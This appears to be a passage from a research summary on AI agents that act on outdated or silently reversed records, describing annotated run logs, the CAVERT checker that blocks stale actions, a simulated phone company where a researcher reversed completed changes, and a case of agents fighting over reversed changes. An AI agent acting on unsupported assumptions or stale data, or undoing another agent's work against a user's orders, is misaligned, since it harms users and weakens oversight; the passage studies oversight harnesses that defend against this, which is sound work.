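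Human annotators also read 360 logs of runs in which the researchers had not planted these problems. They found violations in 43, no violation in 288, and too little evidence to decide in 29. Most violations involved an agent relying on an unsupported assumption, which suggests that ignoring a corrected record is only part of the problem. One of the three sources of logs contained only failed runs, so these figures don't show how common violations are in ordinary work.

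CAVERT uses language models to extract the evidence from a log and fixed rules to judge it. It can also block an action that relies on outdated information and tell the agent what to reread. The researchers compared it with simpler rule-based guidance that had the same power to block actions. CAVERT raised the number of successes from 89 to 122 out of 180 on one set of tasks with planted faults, and from 51 to 75 on another. Telling the agent what to correct, as well as stopping it, seems to matter. In a separate test on long tasks, agents with CAVERT used about 25% more tokens than agents without it.

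A correction can also be undone after agents have carried it out. In the phone company simulation, Heng silently reversed completed changes, and one notice led agents to redo them in all 15 episodes, though nothing forced them to.

To send that notice, the harness had to keep checking whether the completed change still held, because a check made only when the agent acts can't detect a later reversal. Heng caused the reversals deliberately and used only one model, so the test doesn't show how often changes come undone or whether other models would respond as well.

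In a related test, a figure changed after the agent read it but before the agent acted on it. With checks only at the time of the action, the agent used the old figure in all 10 episodes and never reread it unprompted. Liu and colleagues built Concord to refresh outdated readings in such cases.

Redoing the change was right in Heng's test because the reversal was a fault. If another agent had reversed it on a different user's orders, redoing it could have started the kind of fight that Anthropic observed. A notice should therefore identify who reversed the change and on whose authority. If the agents then make and reverse the same change again, the harness should stop them both and ask a person which version to keep.
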